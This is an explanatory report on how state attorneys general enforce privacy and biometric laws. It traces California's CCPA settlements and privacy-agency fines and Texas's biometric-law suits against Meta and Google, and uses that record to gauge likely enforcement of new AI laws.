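# Will State Attorneys General Enforce New Technology Laws? The Record in Privacy and Biometrics and What It Predicts for AI

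## How does a state attorney general enforce a technology law?

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state. *What attorneys general do*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), lists duties that range from criminal appeals to environmental enforcement and include civil suits on the state's behalf. Much of American technology law now depends on the power to bring those suits. States have passed statutes on data privacy, on biometric identifiers such as face scans and fingerprints, and more recently on artificial intelligence. Many of these statutes make the attorney general the only person, or almost the only one, who can sue a company for violating them. If the AG never enforces an AG-only law, a company that ignores it faces no lawsuit under it.

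### The office and its discretion

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, by NAAG's count. Governors appoint five of the others, the legislature picks Maine's, and the state supreme court picks Tennessee's. The governor can dismiss the attorney general at will only in Alaska and Wyoming, according to Horton (2025), in *The Use and Misuse of Consumer Protection Enforcement Authority*. Elsewhere the office runs independently of the governor, and several courts have held that the decision to sue belongs to the attorney general. A legislature can write a statute and fund the office, but it cannot order the attorney general to sue.

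Few staff are available to bring these cases. Stempson (2018), in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of NAAG's handbook, wrote that the states' consumer protection divisions range from two people to 45, and the same people handle car defects and annuity sales. Stempson lists eight factors that may guide which cases they choose, including the number of consumers affected, the case's effect on the law, its publicity value and whether the victims have other remedies. Although it is only one of the eight, the last factor should favor cases under laws that only the attorney general can enforce, because victims usually cannot sue under those laws themselves.

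### Why legislatures choose a single enforcer

The alternative to enforcement by the attorney general alone is a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute themselves. Anyone the company harmed can then decide to sue, and some lawyers take such cases for a share of the proceeds, so the reluctance of any one victim or lawyer matters little. Under a law that only the attorney general can enforce, a resident can send the office a complaint but can't sue under the statute if the office doesn't act.

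The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, surveyed nineteen comprehensive state privacy laws, which give consumers rights over personal data across most industries. Only California's allows private suits, and only over some data breaches, according to *Regulatory Enforcement of State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Legislators probably leave enforcement to the attorney general largely because they fear ruinous damages. Illinois lets individuals sue under its biometric privacy law, and the first jury verdict there, in 2022, found 45,600 violations by one railway company. At $5,000 each, the damages came to $228 million. The judge later vacated the award and the parties settled for $75 million, after the state's supreme court had said that judges may reduce damages to avoid "annihilative liability". A legislator who wants a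 privacy law without that risk can give enforcement to one official who is free to decline a case or settle it cheaply. This is an inference from the numbers, though, and industry lobbying is a less flattering explanation. *State Attorneys General & Privacy* (Bernstein and Frascella, 2025), a study for the advocacy group EPIC, stresses that lobbying and describes many state privacy laws as "performative" and friendly to industry.

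The choice also slows the interpretation of the law, because courts usually work out what a new statute means through private cases. With few suits of any kind, basic terms such as "sale" of data stay unsettled for years, and an attorney general's office that wants to rely on them has little precedent to cite.

### One case, from first notice to settlement

The cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first company to face a public complaint under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in 2020. IAPP traces the case through most of the usual stages of enforcement. The order of these stages varies, and an attorney general's office can skip any that the statute does not require.

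A company first has to come to the office's attention. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026) lists consumer complaints, whistleblowers and prominent news stories as common triggers. Staff may then read the company's advertising or pose as customers before contacting it. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, identified Sephora in a sweep that checked many businesses at once.

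An attorney general often starts by sending a company a letter, either asking it to describe what it does or warning it to stop. A letter can be enough to get the company to change its practices. Citron (2016), in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General*, recounts how Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, wrote to 100 companies whose mobile apps had no privacy policy, giving them thirty days and threatening penalties of $2,500 for every download by a Californian. When Harris also named United Airlines on Twitter, the airline posted a policy within a day. Harris sued Delta after it did not answer its letter.

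Some statutes require the attorney general to warn a company by formal notice. The company then has a cure period in which it can fix the violation and avoid a penalty. The CCPA originally allowed thirty days. Bonta reported in 2021 that 75% of the businesses that received a notice acted to comply within that time. Sephora received a notice but did not act in time. The mandatory cure periods in California and Connecticut, which allowed sixty days, have since lapsed, but the one in Texas's privacy law is permanent.

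Companies and attorneys general can disagree about what counts as a cure. The delivery company DoorDash stopped selling its customers' data after California objected, and asked that the data it had already passed on be deleted. Attorney General Bonta concluded that this did not cure the violation, because a data broker had already resold the data and DoorDash could not restore its customers to the position they were in before the sale.

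The office's main tool against companies that do not comply is the investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that attorneys general, unlike ordinary litigants, can issue before filing a lawsuit. Horton finds that the threshold is very low. It requires only a reasonable suspicion of a violation or, in some states, a reasonable belief that an investigation would serve the public interest. Attorneys general can also send the demand to third parties who merely hold relevant information, and most courts accept the attorney general's assertion that the statute covers the practice.

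The state then sues or, much more often, reaches a settlement. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company promises to change its conduct, sometimes with a payment, and the state files no complaint. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, often on the same day as the settlement, and a company that breaks the terms risks contempt of court. Few cases reach a verdict, which Horton attributes largely to defendants' fear that a trial would do more harm to their finances and reputation. Sephora, for example, paid $1.2 million in August 2022 and accepted two years of assessment and monitoring.

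The public sees very little of this process until it ends. California announced its early CCPA complaints only when it announced the settlements that resolved them, so Sephora's notice, its thirty-day cure period and the investigation were all private. Investigative demands usually stay confidential too, although Reuters warns companies that public-records laws differ widely between states. Some offices publish partial accounts. California has posted anonymized summaries of its notices, and Connecticut disclosed that it sent ten cure notices in the first six months of its privacy law.

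Bernstein and Frascella read press releases from 2020 to 2024 by 56 attorneys general, including those of the territories and the District of Columbia. They found 222 separate privacy-related cases and settlements, but only about 35 letters and 20 investigations of named companies. Attorneys general send letters more often than they sue, so the imbalance reflects what they choose to announce. A count of public actions is therefore a minimum. An office with no public actions may be inactive, or it may be getting companies to comply through letters it doesn't announce.

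### How a small penalty becomes a large one

Most of these statutes set a civil penalty "per violation", so modest amounts can add up to large totals. The CCPA allows up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. If a retailer's website ignored opt-out requests from 100,000 Californians and a court counted each person as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or $750 million if the court found intent. Sephora's $1.2 million settlement equals the maximum for 480 unintentional violations.

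The total therefore depends mainly on how a court counts violations, and two New Mexico cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show how much the count can change it. In a child-safety trial that ended in March 2026, the state's lawyers counted 207,800 monthly teenage users and asked for more than $2 billion. The jury counted 37,500 and, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), applied the $5,000 maximum to each of them under two separate claims, for a total of $375 million. Both calculations used the same rate, so the lower count alone reduced the state's figure by more than four fifths.

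In September a second jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and harmful content, and counted 43,899,720 violations. This time the judge was to set the penalty, and the state again asked for $5,000 per violation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). That comes to about $219 billion. The judge ordered $25 billion, according to Hendricks' *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026), or roughly $569 per violation.

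Both figures come from trials, which are rare. In an ordinary case, the theoretical maximum penalty affects settlement negotiations, where neither side can be sure how a court would count violations.

### Older laws for new conduct

New Mexico won both verdicts under its Unfair Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. Every state has one of these older statutes, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. Congress set the pattern in 1914 with the act that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and most state versions follow a 1967 model law. Texas has the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), and California has the Unfair Competition Law.

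Attorneys general used state consumer protection laws for privacy cases long before privacy statutes existed, and they still do. Nearly every case that Bernstein and Frascella classed as data privacy, meaning wrongful collection or use of personal data, included a claim under one of these laws.

An office has good reasons to use the older law. Its lawyers know the precedents. A cure period in a new statute generally protects a company only against claims under that statute. New privacy laws also have size thresholds and exemptions. About a third of the first thirty or so complaints that Connecticut received under its privacy law concerned organizations or data that the law does not cover. The older law can also cover earlier conduct. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) recounts that the New Mexico case drew on Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 promise never to sell users' information.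 No state passed a comprehensive privacy law until eight years after that promise. Using the older law does not necessarily mean smaller penalties, since California's general law carries the same $2,500 per violation as the CCPA's basic rate.

The drawback is that violations can be hard to prove. A deception claim requires a misleading statement or omission. If a company has promised nothing, the state must argue that the practice was unfair, which is harder, and some states' laws do not cover unfairness at all. Citron gives the early example of DoubleClick, an advertising company that tracked people across websites. The FTC dropped its inquiry in 2001 because the company had broken no promise, but ten attorneys general continued, arguing that tracking people without clear notice was itself unfair, and obtained a settlement. They would not have needed this argument under a statute that simply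 required notice. For this reason, Bernstein and Frascella expect newer laws to make violations easier to prove.

An attorney general can also sue under both a specific privacy law and the state's general consumer protection law. Sephora's privacy policy said the company did not sell personal information, so the facts behind the CCPA claims about its sales would also have supported a deception claim. In many states, a violation of a specific privacy law is automatically a violation of the general law.

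### Four separate questions

"Will the attorney general enforce this law?" is really four questions.

1. Will the office act on the conduct at all?
2. If it does, will it plead the new statute?
3. Will the company pay a penalty?
4. How long will all this take?

A state attorney general can bring a privacy case without using a new privacy statute. In 2023 California reached a $93 million settlement with Google over its tracking of users' locations. IAPP's history of CCPA actions omits this case, going from Sephora in 2022 to DoorDash in 2024. Quinn Emanuel groups it with the CCPA cases. Anyone counting enforcement actions has to choose between these classifications, and the AI lawsuits of 2026 require the same choice. The distinction may hardly matter to a company, which pays either way, but it matters a great deal to a legislature that wants to know whether its new statute added anything.

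A statute can get companies to comply without penalizing them. Under the CCPA, three quarters of the California businesses notified of alleged violations moved to comply within thirty days, and fixing the problem spared them a fine. A low number of penalties is therefore weak evidence that companies are ignoring a law, although the number would also be low if nobody were checking.

How soon a law is enforced depends as much on the attorney general's office as on the statute. Texas's attorney general sued Arity, a data subsidiary of the insurer Allstate, roughly half a year after the state's privacy law took effect. The state's biometric law, which eventually led to a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, was on the books for more than a decade before the first case was brought under it.

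## How often has California enforced its privacy law?

The CCPA took effect in January 2020, but California's attorney general could not enforce it until July 1 of that year, according to the law firm Proskauer. The office announced its first action, a settlement with Sephora, on August 24, 2022, almost 26 months after it could begin enforcement. By early December 2026 it had announced at least nine actions under the statute, eight of them since the start of 2024.

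Until July 2023, only the attorney general could enforce the CCPA, except that consumers could sue over some data breaches. A new state agency then gained enforcement power too. The attorney general brought one public case in the first three years of enforcement, the closest California comes to a test of a law that only the attorney general can enforce.

### Nine settlements

The California Attorney General has brought nine cases under the state's privacy law, and all nine companies settled. *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the first six, from Sephora to the game developer Jam City. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) counts Disney's as the seventh. The other two cases involved General Motors and Lyft.

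| Date | Company | Penalty | Conduct the state alleged | CCPA requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million | Sold data without saying so; ignored browser opt-out signals | Notice of sale; right to opt out |
| February 2024 | DoorDash | $375,000 | Sold customers' data without notice or a chance to opt out | Notice of sale; right to opt out |
| June 2024 | Tilting Point | $500,000 | Collected and shared children's data from a SpongeBob game without parental consent | Consent for children's data |
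| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Did not let readers opt out of targeted ads; shared data suggesting serious illness | Right to opt out; safeguards for data passed to others |
| October 2025 | Sling TV | $530,000 | Made the opt-out hard to find and use; protected children's data poorly | Easy opt-out; consent for children's data |
| November 2025 | Jam City | $1.4 million | Had no compliant opt-out in any of 21 game apps; shared some teenagers' data without consent | Right to opt out; consent for under-16s |
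| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied opt-outs to one device or service at a time | Right to opt out |
| May 2026 | General Motors | $12.75 million | Sold drivers' location and driving data to data brokers | Data minimization |
| October 2026 | Lyft | $1.8 million | Offered no way to opt out inside its app | Right to opt out |

Seven of the nine cases mainly concern Californians' right, under section 1798.120 of the state's Civil Code, to tell a business to stop selling their personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Section 1798.135 covers the links and signals they use to do it. Sephora ignored one such signal, Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends the request to every site a person visits. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the complaint also cited a missing "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link and the lack of contracts that would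 have kept Sephora's data transfers from counting as sales.

Later cases are about opt-outs that exist but work badly. Sling TV steered customers toward cookie settings that did not fully stop the sale of their data. To opt out fully, they had to find a link to a webform, and even logged-in customers had to enter a name, address, email and phone number that Sling TV already had. Disney's webform had no effect on the code that sent data from its television apps to advertising companies, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'* reports that the attorney general called Lyft's opt-out process "cumbersome".

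The Disney case also stretched the rule somewhat. In IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, the privacy lawyer Daniel Goldberg says the office's position is that a company that can recognize a customer across its services for advertising should be able to apply that customer's opt-out across them too. Other companies now have to take that reading seriously, although it comes from a settlement, not a contested ruling.

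The General Motors case differs from the others. White explains in *California authorities announce largest CCPA fine to date* that the company collected driving and location data through OnStar Smart Driver, a connected-car service. Dupree and Bates (2026) report in *California Reaches Record $12.75 Million CCPA Settlement with General Motors* that it then sold the data to brokers, which conflicted with its own privacy policy. This was the state's first public case about data minimization, the rule that a business may collect and keep only what it reasonably needs for its stated purpose. The enforcement team was also larger than usual. Pillsbury's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* lists district attorneys from four counties alongside the attorney general, with help from the new privacy agency.

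### Are the pace and the penalties rising?

Bonta said "The kid gloves are coming off" when he announced the Sephora settlement, International Business Times reported. The next CCPA settlement came 18 months later. In the spring of 2024, the trade publication AdExchanger counted only two major settlements in the four years since the law took effect.

The office announced one action in 2022, none in 2023, two in 2024, three in 2025 and three in 2026 through early December. The pace very probably rose, although nine cases is a small sample. Only one case, Sephora, came before September 2023, the midpoint between July 2020 and December 2026. If the pace had been constant, each case would have been equally likely to fall in either half of that period, and the chance of one or none of the nine falling in the first half would be 10 in 512, or about 2%. The calculation assumes that the cases are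 independent, which is not quite true, since two came out of the same investigation of streaming services. It is harder to say whether the pace is still rising, because 2026 has so far only matched 2025.

The penalties have grown too. The three settlements up to 2024 averaged about $690,000, the three in 2025 averaged about $1.2 million, and the 2026 settlements with Disney and Lyft averaged about $2.3 million. General Motors then paid more than the other eight companies combined, bringing the total for all nine to about $22.9 million.

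These sums are small compared with what the statute allows. At the maximum of $2,500 per unintentional violation, Disney's penalty would cover 1,100 violations and General Motors' would cover 5,100. Both companies have far more Californian customers than that. But the penalties may understate what enforcement costs a company. Goldberg thinks Disney's fine was minor compared with the cost of responding to the investigation and fixing its systems. The settlements also require companies to change their products. Sling TV, for example, must put an opt-out inside its television apps and let parents set up a child's profile with the sale of data turned off by default.

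### Privacy cases under other laws

The nine cases are only part of California's privacy enforcement, and a minority of it by value. The state's $93 million location-tracking settlement with Google in 2023, which rested on older consumer protection laws, is about four times the total of all the CCPA settlements on the list. If it counted as a CCPA case, 2023 would go from having no settlements to having by far the largest total, and the later rise in penalties would disappear.

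Several data-breach cases also fall outside the list. In 2024 the software company Blackbaud paid California $6.75 million under consumer protection and privacy laws. In November 2025 the education company Illuminate agreed to pay the state $3.25 million after a hacker used a former employee's login to steal students' records. The California Attorney General's Office described that case as its first under a separate student privacy statute. In October 2026 the office announced a $6 million settlement over the 2023 breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, subject to a bankruptcy court's approval (*Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026). Counting these cases would make California's enforcement record look larger, but they concern how well companies guard data, so they add little evidence on whether the state enforces the rights that were new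 in the CCPA.

CCPA cases are not always easy to separate from others, because the office often sues under more than one law. The Sling TV complaint relied on both the CCPA and the Unfair Competition Law (Engrav and Haberman, *Summary of 2025 State AG Privacy Enforcement Actions*, 2025). The Lyft case did too, according to the office's announcement, *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Both belong on the list because the office brought them at least partly under the CCPA. But it might have been able to sue either company under the older Unfair Competition Law if the CCPA had never passed, so it is hard to say how many of the nine actions the CCPA caused.

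### Notices, cures and sweeps

The office did more than bring one public case in three years. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Signals CCPA Enforcement Priorities in $1.2 Million Sephora Settlement* (2022) points out that before the Sephora case, the office published summaries of its CCPA work without naming the companies. The summaries from 2021 describe, for example, a carmaker that collected personal information from people taking test drives without telling them, and a grocery chain whose loyalty program lacked a required notice. The businesses changed their practices after hearing from the state.

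Bonta reported the same year that 75% of notified businesses acted to comply within thirty days. Some of the rest were still within their thirty days and others were under investigation, so the final share could have been higher. But the office was assessing its own results, and because the businesses weren't named, outsiders couldn't check whether a company had fixed the problem or only rewritten its privacy policy. The figure is decent evidence that businesses respond to letters, but weaker evidence that the response lasts.

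The guaranteed cure period ended in January 2023. Since then the office may give a company time to fix a violation but does not have to. The office announced no CCPA settlement in 2023. The next one, with DoorDash, arose under the old system, since it depended on whether the company had cured its violation. The change may still have contributed to the increase in 2025 and 2026, because investigations take long enough that cases opened in 2023 would become public about then.

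The sweep of streaming services gives some idea of how long a case takes. The office announced the sweep in January 2024. It settled with Sling TV 21 months after the announcement and with Disney after about two years. Troutman Pepper Locke's *California AG Announces Largest CCPA Enforcement Settlement to Date* identifies the Disney settlement as the second from that sweep. The Sephora case came from an earlier sweep of online retailers, so at least three of the nine cases began with sweeps.

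Other sweeps have covered loyalty programs, employees' information, opt-out requests on mobile apps and the location data industry. None of the nine settlements is about loyalty programs or employees. The Jam City and Lyft cases both involved opt-outs in mobile apps, but that does not show that either began with the mobile app sweep. Companies in the sweeps that led to no public case may have complied, or the office may have stopped pursuing them.

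The most recent sweep is about surveillance pricing, which means using a person's data to set an individual price for them. In January 2026 the office wrote to large retailers, grocers and hotels to ask how they use browsing history, location and similar data in pricing, and what pricing experiments they have run. The office's legal theory is based on the CCPA's purpose limitation, which restricts a business to uses of data that consumers would reasonably expect. If this sweep moves at the same speed as the streaming cases, the first settlement would come between late 2027 and early 2028. It could well take longer, because a hidden pricing system is harder to examine than a broken opt-out link.

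### Does a dedicated agency act more often?

In 2020, California voters passed a ballot measure that expanded the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy. The agency is a useful comparison to the attorney general because it enforces the same statute against the same companies. Unlike the attorney general, it can impose a fine without going to court. Its enforcement staff investigate, and its board decides the outcome.

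California's dedicated privacy agency was also slow to start. It could enforce the CCPA from July 2023, but a lawsuit delayed part of its authority until early 2024. Its first CCPA decision, a $632,500 fine for the carmaker Honda, came in March 2025, roughly a year after the court delay ended. That was about 20 months after the agency's start date, compared with almost 26 for the attorney general.

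In 2025 the board also fined the clothing company Todd Snyder, whose misconfigured privacy portal failed to process opt-out requests for 40 days. Syrenis, a privacy software vendor, puts the fine at $345,178. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million that September. In February 2026 the board ruled against Ford and against PlayOn, which sells digital tickets to high school sports. PlayOn paid $1.1 million. In August the board decided its first case against a data broker under both the CCPA and the Delete Act, a separate law that requires brokers to register with the agency. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists the date and the law for each of these 2026 cases.

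In November 2026, CalPrivacy announced four CCPA decisions within ten days. The largest fine was $2.975 million, for FedEx. The agency alleged that FedEx had falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information (CalPrivacy, *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026). Sephora had made much the same false statement before its settlement four years earlier.

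Hertz and the clothing retailer Filson came next. Hertz must pay $1.55 million and test its opt-outs every quarter. Filson was fined only $217,987 because it had shown it could not pay a multimillion-dollar fine, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The board also ordered Filson to stop passing data from customers' devices to advertising companies until it can certify that it complies. That order may well hurt Filson more than the fine, since it depends on online advertising.

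The fourth company was Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles. According to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026), the agency observed that clicking "Decline All" on the company's website could itself send personal information to Meta. CalPrivacy also found at least five violations for each affected visit after an opt-out, because one tracker could pass a visitor's data to several advertising companies. At the statute's basic rate of $2,500 per violation, the $910,986 fine equals the maximum for about 73 visits with five violations each.

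From March 2025 through November 2026, CalPrivacy issued at least ten CCPA decisions on its own. In the same period, the attorney general announced five settlements alone, plus one with General Motors that the two offices worked on together. Half of the agency's decisions date from August 2026 or later, and in July 2026 the count was five cases to the attorney general's four. The amounts are also similar. FedEx's fine is slightly larger than Disney's penalty, and neither office has come near the General Motors figure in a case it handled alone.

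The agency is much further ahead of the attorney general when cases against data brokers are included. By November 2026 it had brought 17 of them, mostly under the Delete Act. These cases are easier because whether a company registered on time is usually a simple question of fact. The attorney general has no equivalent run of small, quick cases under the CCPA. A law seems to attract far more enforcement when it sets a clear duty that staff can check against a list than when they have to investigate how a website works.

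CalPrivacy also discloses more about its unfinished work. In 2024 its enforcement head, Michael Macko, put the number of investigations "in the double digits", as Appel reported in *Compliance Week*. *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a "New Era of Privacy Enforcement"* (Whitelock and Mulligan, 2025) reports that by September 2025 he was speaking of hundreds of open investigations. The agency had by then issued two CCPA decisions and was about to announce a third, so most of those investigations had not become public cases, and many may never do so.

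Complaints to the agency have also increased. *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2025) reported 8,265 complaints between July 2023 and early September 2025, and a later *Enforcement Update* (Macko, 2026) put the total at 12,546 by the end of March 2026. The agency received about 147 complaints a week over those last seven months, twice the earlier average. Five CCPA decisions had come out by the end of March, or one for every 2,500 complaints. Even a specialist agency therefore has to leave nearly all complaints without a public case. The ratio does not measure how many violations go unpunished, because many complaints will be duplicates or will describe nothing illegal.

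An agency like this could be expected to do more, because its staff work only on privacy and include technologists who can test websites directly. Macko has called its enforcement division the largest in the country devoted solely to privacy, according to Mondaq. In July 2026 the agency also began its first formal audit, of platforms for app-based transportation, delivery and task work, Pillsbury reports. But the agency also benefited from the attorney general's earlier work. By the time of its first decision, companies could already see from the Sephora and DoorDash cases what the state considered a sale of data and an adequate opt-out. An agency that had started in 2020 with unsettled rules might have been nearly as slow as the attorney general was.

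The attorney general announced three CCPA actions in the five years to June 2025 and six in the next seventeen months, the same period in which the agency became active. Cooley (2026) reads the Disney settlement as a sign that the attorney general's office has not given up its enforcement role. The two offices may be pushing each other to act, or both may have finished investigations that they opened around the same time. Companies faced at least ten public CCPA actions in the first eleven months of 2026, and the attorney general took part in three of them.

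## Why did Texas leave its biometric law unused for over a decade, and what changed?

California's attorney general took almost 26 months to announce a first case under the CCPA. Texas had a biometric privacy law for more than twenty years before any attorney general sued under it. Ken Paxton filed two suits in 2022, against Meta and Google. Both companies settled, each for more than a hundred times what General Motors paid in California's largest CCPA case.

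### What the law forbids

The Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, known as CUBI, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and records of hand or face geometry. A company must inform a person and get their consent before capturing one of these for a commercial purpose. It may then disclose the identifier only in a few situations, such as to complete a payment the person requested. It must normally destroy the identifier within a year after the reason for collecting it ends.

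The current text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, sets a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, ten times the CCPA's basic rate. The attorney general can sue to collect it, but individuals have no right to sue. The statute has no cure period or minimum company size, so an attorney general faces fewer obstacles than under most newer privacy laws.

### 2001 or 2009?

The legislature's records support dating the Texas biometric law to 2001, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* does. Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent* and CPO Magazine date it to 2009.

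The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect on September 1, 2001, and already contained the ban on capture without consent, the $25,000 penalty and the attorney general's power to sue. The Senate passed the bill 30 to 0. The House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001) lists only one witness, who spoke in favor of the bill for the computer maker Compaq.

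The later date comes from a reorganization of the state's business statutes, which gave the law a new section number on April 1, 2009. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes this revision as "nonsubstantive" and says the legal staff took "meticulous care" not to change what any law meant. The history note under the current section starts with the reorganization instead of the 2001 act, which is probably how the mistake spread.

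A second act, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the collection and use of biometric identifiers*, did change the law on September 1, 2009. It narrowed when a company may disclose an identifier and added the one-year deadline for destroying it. The attorney general could have sued over capture without consent since 2001, but over a missed deadline only after the 2009 change.

| Clock starts | Event | Wait until the first suit, February 14, 2022 |
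|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2001 | Capture ban, penalty and power to sue take effect | 20 years, 5 months |
| April 1, 2009 | Law gets a new section number | 12 years, 10 months |
| September 1, 2009 | Destruction deadline takes effect | 12 years, 5 months |
| 2011 | Facebook starts suggesting names for faces in photos | 10 to 11 years |

The time to first action should be measured from 2001, because the first suit was mainly about capture without consent. Measuring from April 2009 would shorten the wait by more than a third. Measuring from 2011 shows instead how long Texas left a large, well-known target alone.

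### Texas v. Meta

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature, which the company turned on automatically, compared faces in users' photos and suggested names for them. The Texas Attorney General later alleged that for more than a decade the software had captured the face geometry of people in virtually every uploaded photo. Facebook users in Illinois sued first, under a similar state law, and the company settled for $650 million. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates.

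Paxton sued Facebook three months later, in Harrison County in East Texas. The law firm Thompson Coburn quotes the state's three claims under CUBI, which allege that Facebook captured identifiers without informed consent, disclosed them to others and failed to destroy them within a reasonable time. The state added deception claims under the DTPA, Texas's general consumer protection law, which carried penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Texas could have sued under the DTPA alone, but CUBI let it ask for two and a half times as much per violation without having to prove that Facebook had misled anyone.

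Paxton said the penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook's parent company* (2022). At $25,000 each, four million violations would come to $100 billion. Meta called the claims meritless.

The best-documented pretrial dispute was over whether the state could question Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, under oath. Texas courts give top executives some protection from such depositions. A party seeking one must either show, at least arguably, that the executive has unique or superior personal knowledge, or try less intrusive methods first and show that they were not enough.

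Meta argued that Texas had met neither condition. The company had already provided 20 witnesses and more than 300,000 pages of documents, and it said Zuckerberg was not directly involved in developing or managing Tag Suggestions. This account comes from the Texas Civil Justice League, an advocacy group that sided with Meta. Keller Postman, a private firm that represented the state, reported that a court had also ordered Meta to produce Zuckerberg's documents.

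The trial judge allowed the deposition, and in January 2024 an appeals court in Texarkana left that order in place. *In Re Meta Platforms, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Rambin, 2024) does not discuss the evidence because much of it was confidential. Thirteen days later, the Supreme Court of Texas put the deposition on hold (*Orders Pronounced January 29, 2024*, 2024).

That court never decided the question. The two sides reached a settlement in principle after a mediation on May 30, 2024, and the news came out a little more than a week before the trial was due to start (Casady, *Texas Supreme Court Abates Meta Lawsuit in Light of Tentative Settlement*, 2024). In August the court dismissed Meta's petition without opposition (Supreme Court of Texas, *Orders Pronounced August 9, 2024*, 2024). Meta had reason to fear both the deposition and a jury, and nothing public shows which did more to raise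 the settlement amount.

Paxton announced the final settlement on July 30, 2024, about 29 months after filing suit. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years and admitted no violation. The state had accused Meta of capturing the data of millions of Texans, but the payment equals the maximum CUBI penalty for 56,000 violations. Paxton's office described the case as the first lawsuit and first settlement under the statute.

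Meta also accepted a court order barring it from using biometric data in ways that violate CUBI or the DTPA, and agreed to notify the state about certain biometric projects. *Texas AG's Settlement of Facial Recognition Suit Is One More Signal* (George and Newman, 2024) reports that the settlement sets up notice and dispute-resolution steps that come before any future lawsuit over biometrics. CUBI has no cure period, so in return for its concessions Meta may have negotiated something close to one.

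### Two suits against Google, one settlement

Paxton had already sued Google in January 2022, a few weeks before the Meta case. The state accused Google of misleading people about how it tracked their location and what it collected while they browsed in "Incognito" mode. Texas brought the suit under the DTPA, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

Texas filed its CUBI suit against Google in Midland in October 2022. The suit covered Google Photos, the voice-operated Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a smart home device that can recognize faces. Texas alleged that Google stored the face geometry of anyone who appeared in an uploaded photo, including people in the background, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans' biometric data* (2022). Many of those people would not have known about the photo, so they could hardly have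 consented. A Google spokesperson called the suit "another breathless lawsuit".

In January 2025 an appeals court ruled that Texas had not shown that its courts had jurisdiction over Google in the location suit. *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits* (Casady, 2025) reports that within three months, defendants in two other state lawsuits, including Allstate, were citing the decision. Also in January, a different appeals court let Google question the state under oath in both the location and biometric suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Given Depositions With Texas in Tracking, Biometric Suits* (2025).

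Google nevertheless agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to end both cases, and the two sides completed the agreement that October. As part of the agreement, the Supreme Court of Texas vacated the jurisdiction ruling in its *Orders Pronounced October 24, 2025* (2025), so other defendants can no longer rely on it as a standing judgment.

The $1.375 billion settlement covered two lawsuits, only one of which used CUBI, so CUBI's share can only be estimated. California settled its location claims against Google for $93 million in 2023, and a group of 40 states settled theirs for $391 million in 2022. If Texas's location claims were worth as much as California's, they would make up about 7% of the settlement, and the biometric and Incognito claims would make up the rest. The jurisdiction ruling should also have made the DTPA suit cheaper to settle. CUBI therefore probably brought in most of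 the money, but this is a rough inference, since the Incognito claims may have been valuable and Texas may have bargained harder than California.

No third CUBI suit appears to have followed by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the legislature has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop or train AI systems from CUBI, effective January 2026, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. Tag Suggestions would probably still break the law, because its purpose was to identify people in photos. A company that trains an image generator on photos of Texans now faces much less legal risk under CUBI.

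### A newer law, used within months

The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), the state's comprehensive privacy law, took effect on July 1, 2024, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Paxton's office first used it in January 2025, when it sued Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over the collection and sale of drivers' data. The wait was between six and seven months, including the cure period that the TDPSA requires before any suit, compared with 245 months for CUBI.

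The office had prepared for the new law. On June 4, 2024, it announced a team within its Consumer Protection Division to enforce privacy statutes, including the TDPSA, CUBI and the state's data broker law. It expected the team to become one of the largest of its kind in the country. Two days later it opened an investigation into carmakers it suspected of secretly collecting drivers' data and selling it to insurers and others. On June 18 it notified more than 100 companies that they had apparently failed to register as data brokers. When the TDPSA took effect two weeks later, Paxton's staff were already investigating the trade in driving data, which would be the subject of the Allstate suit.

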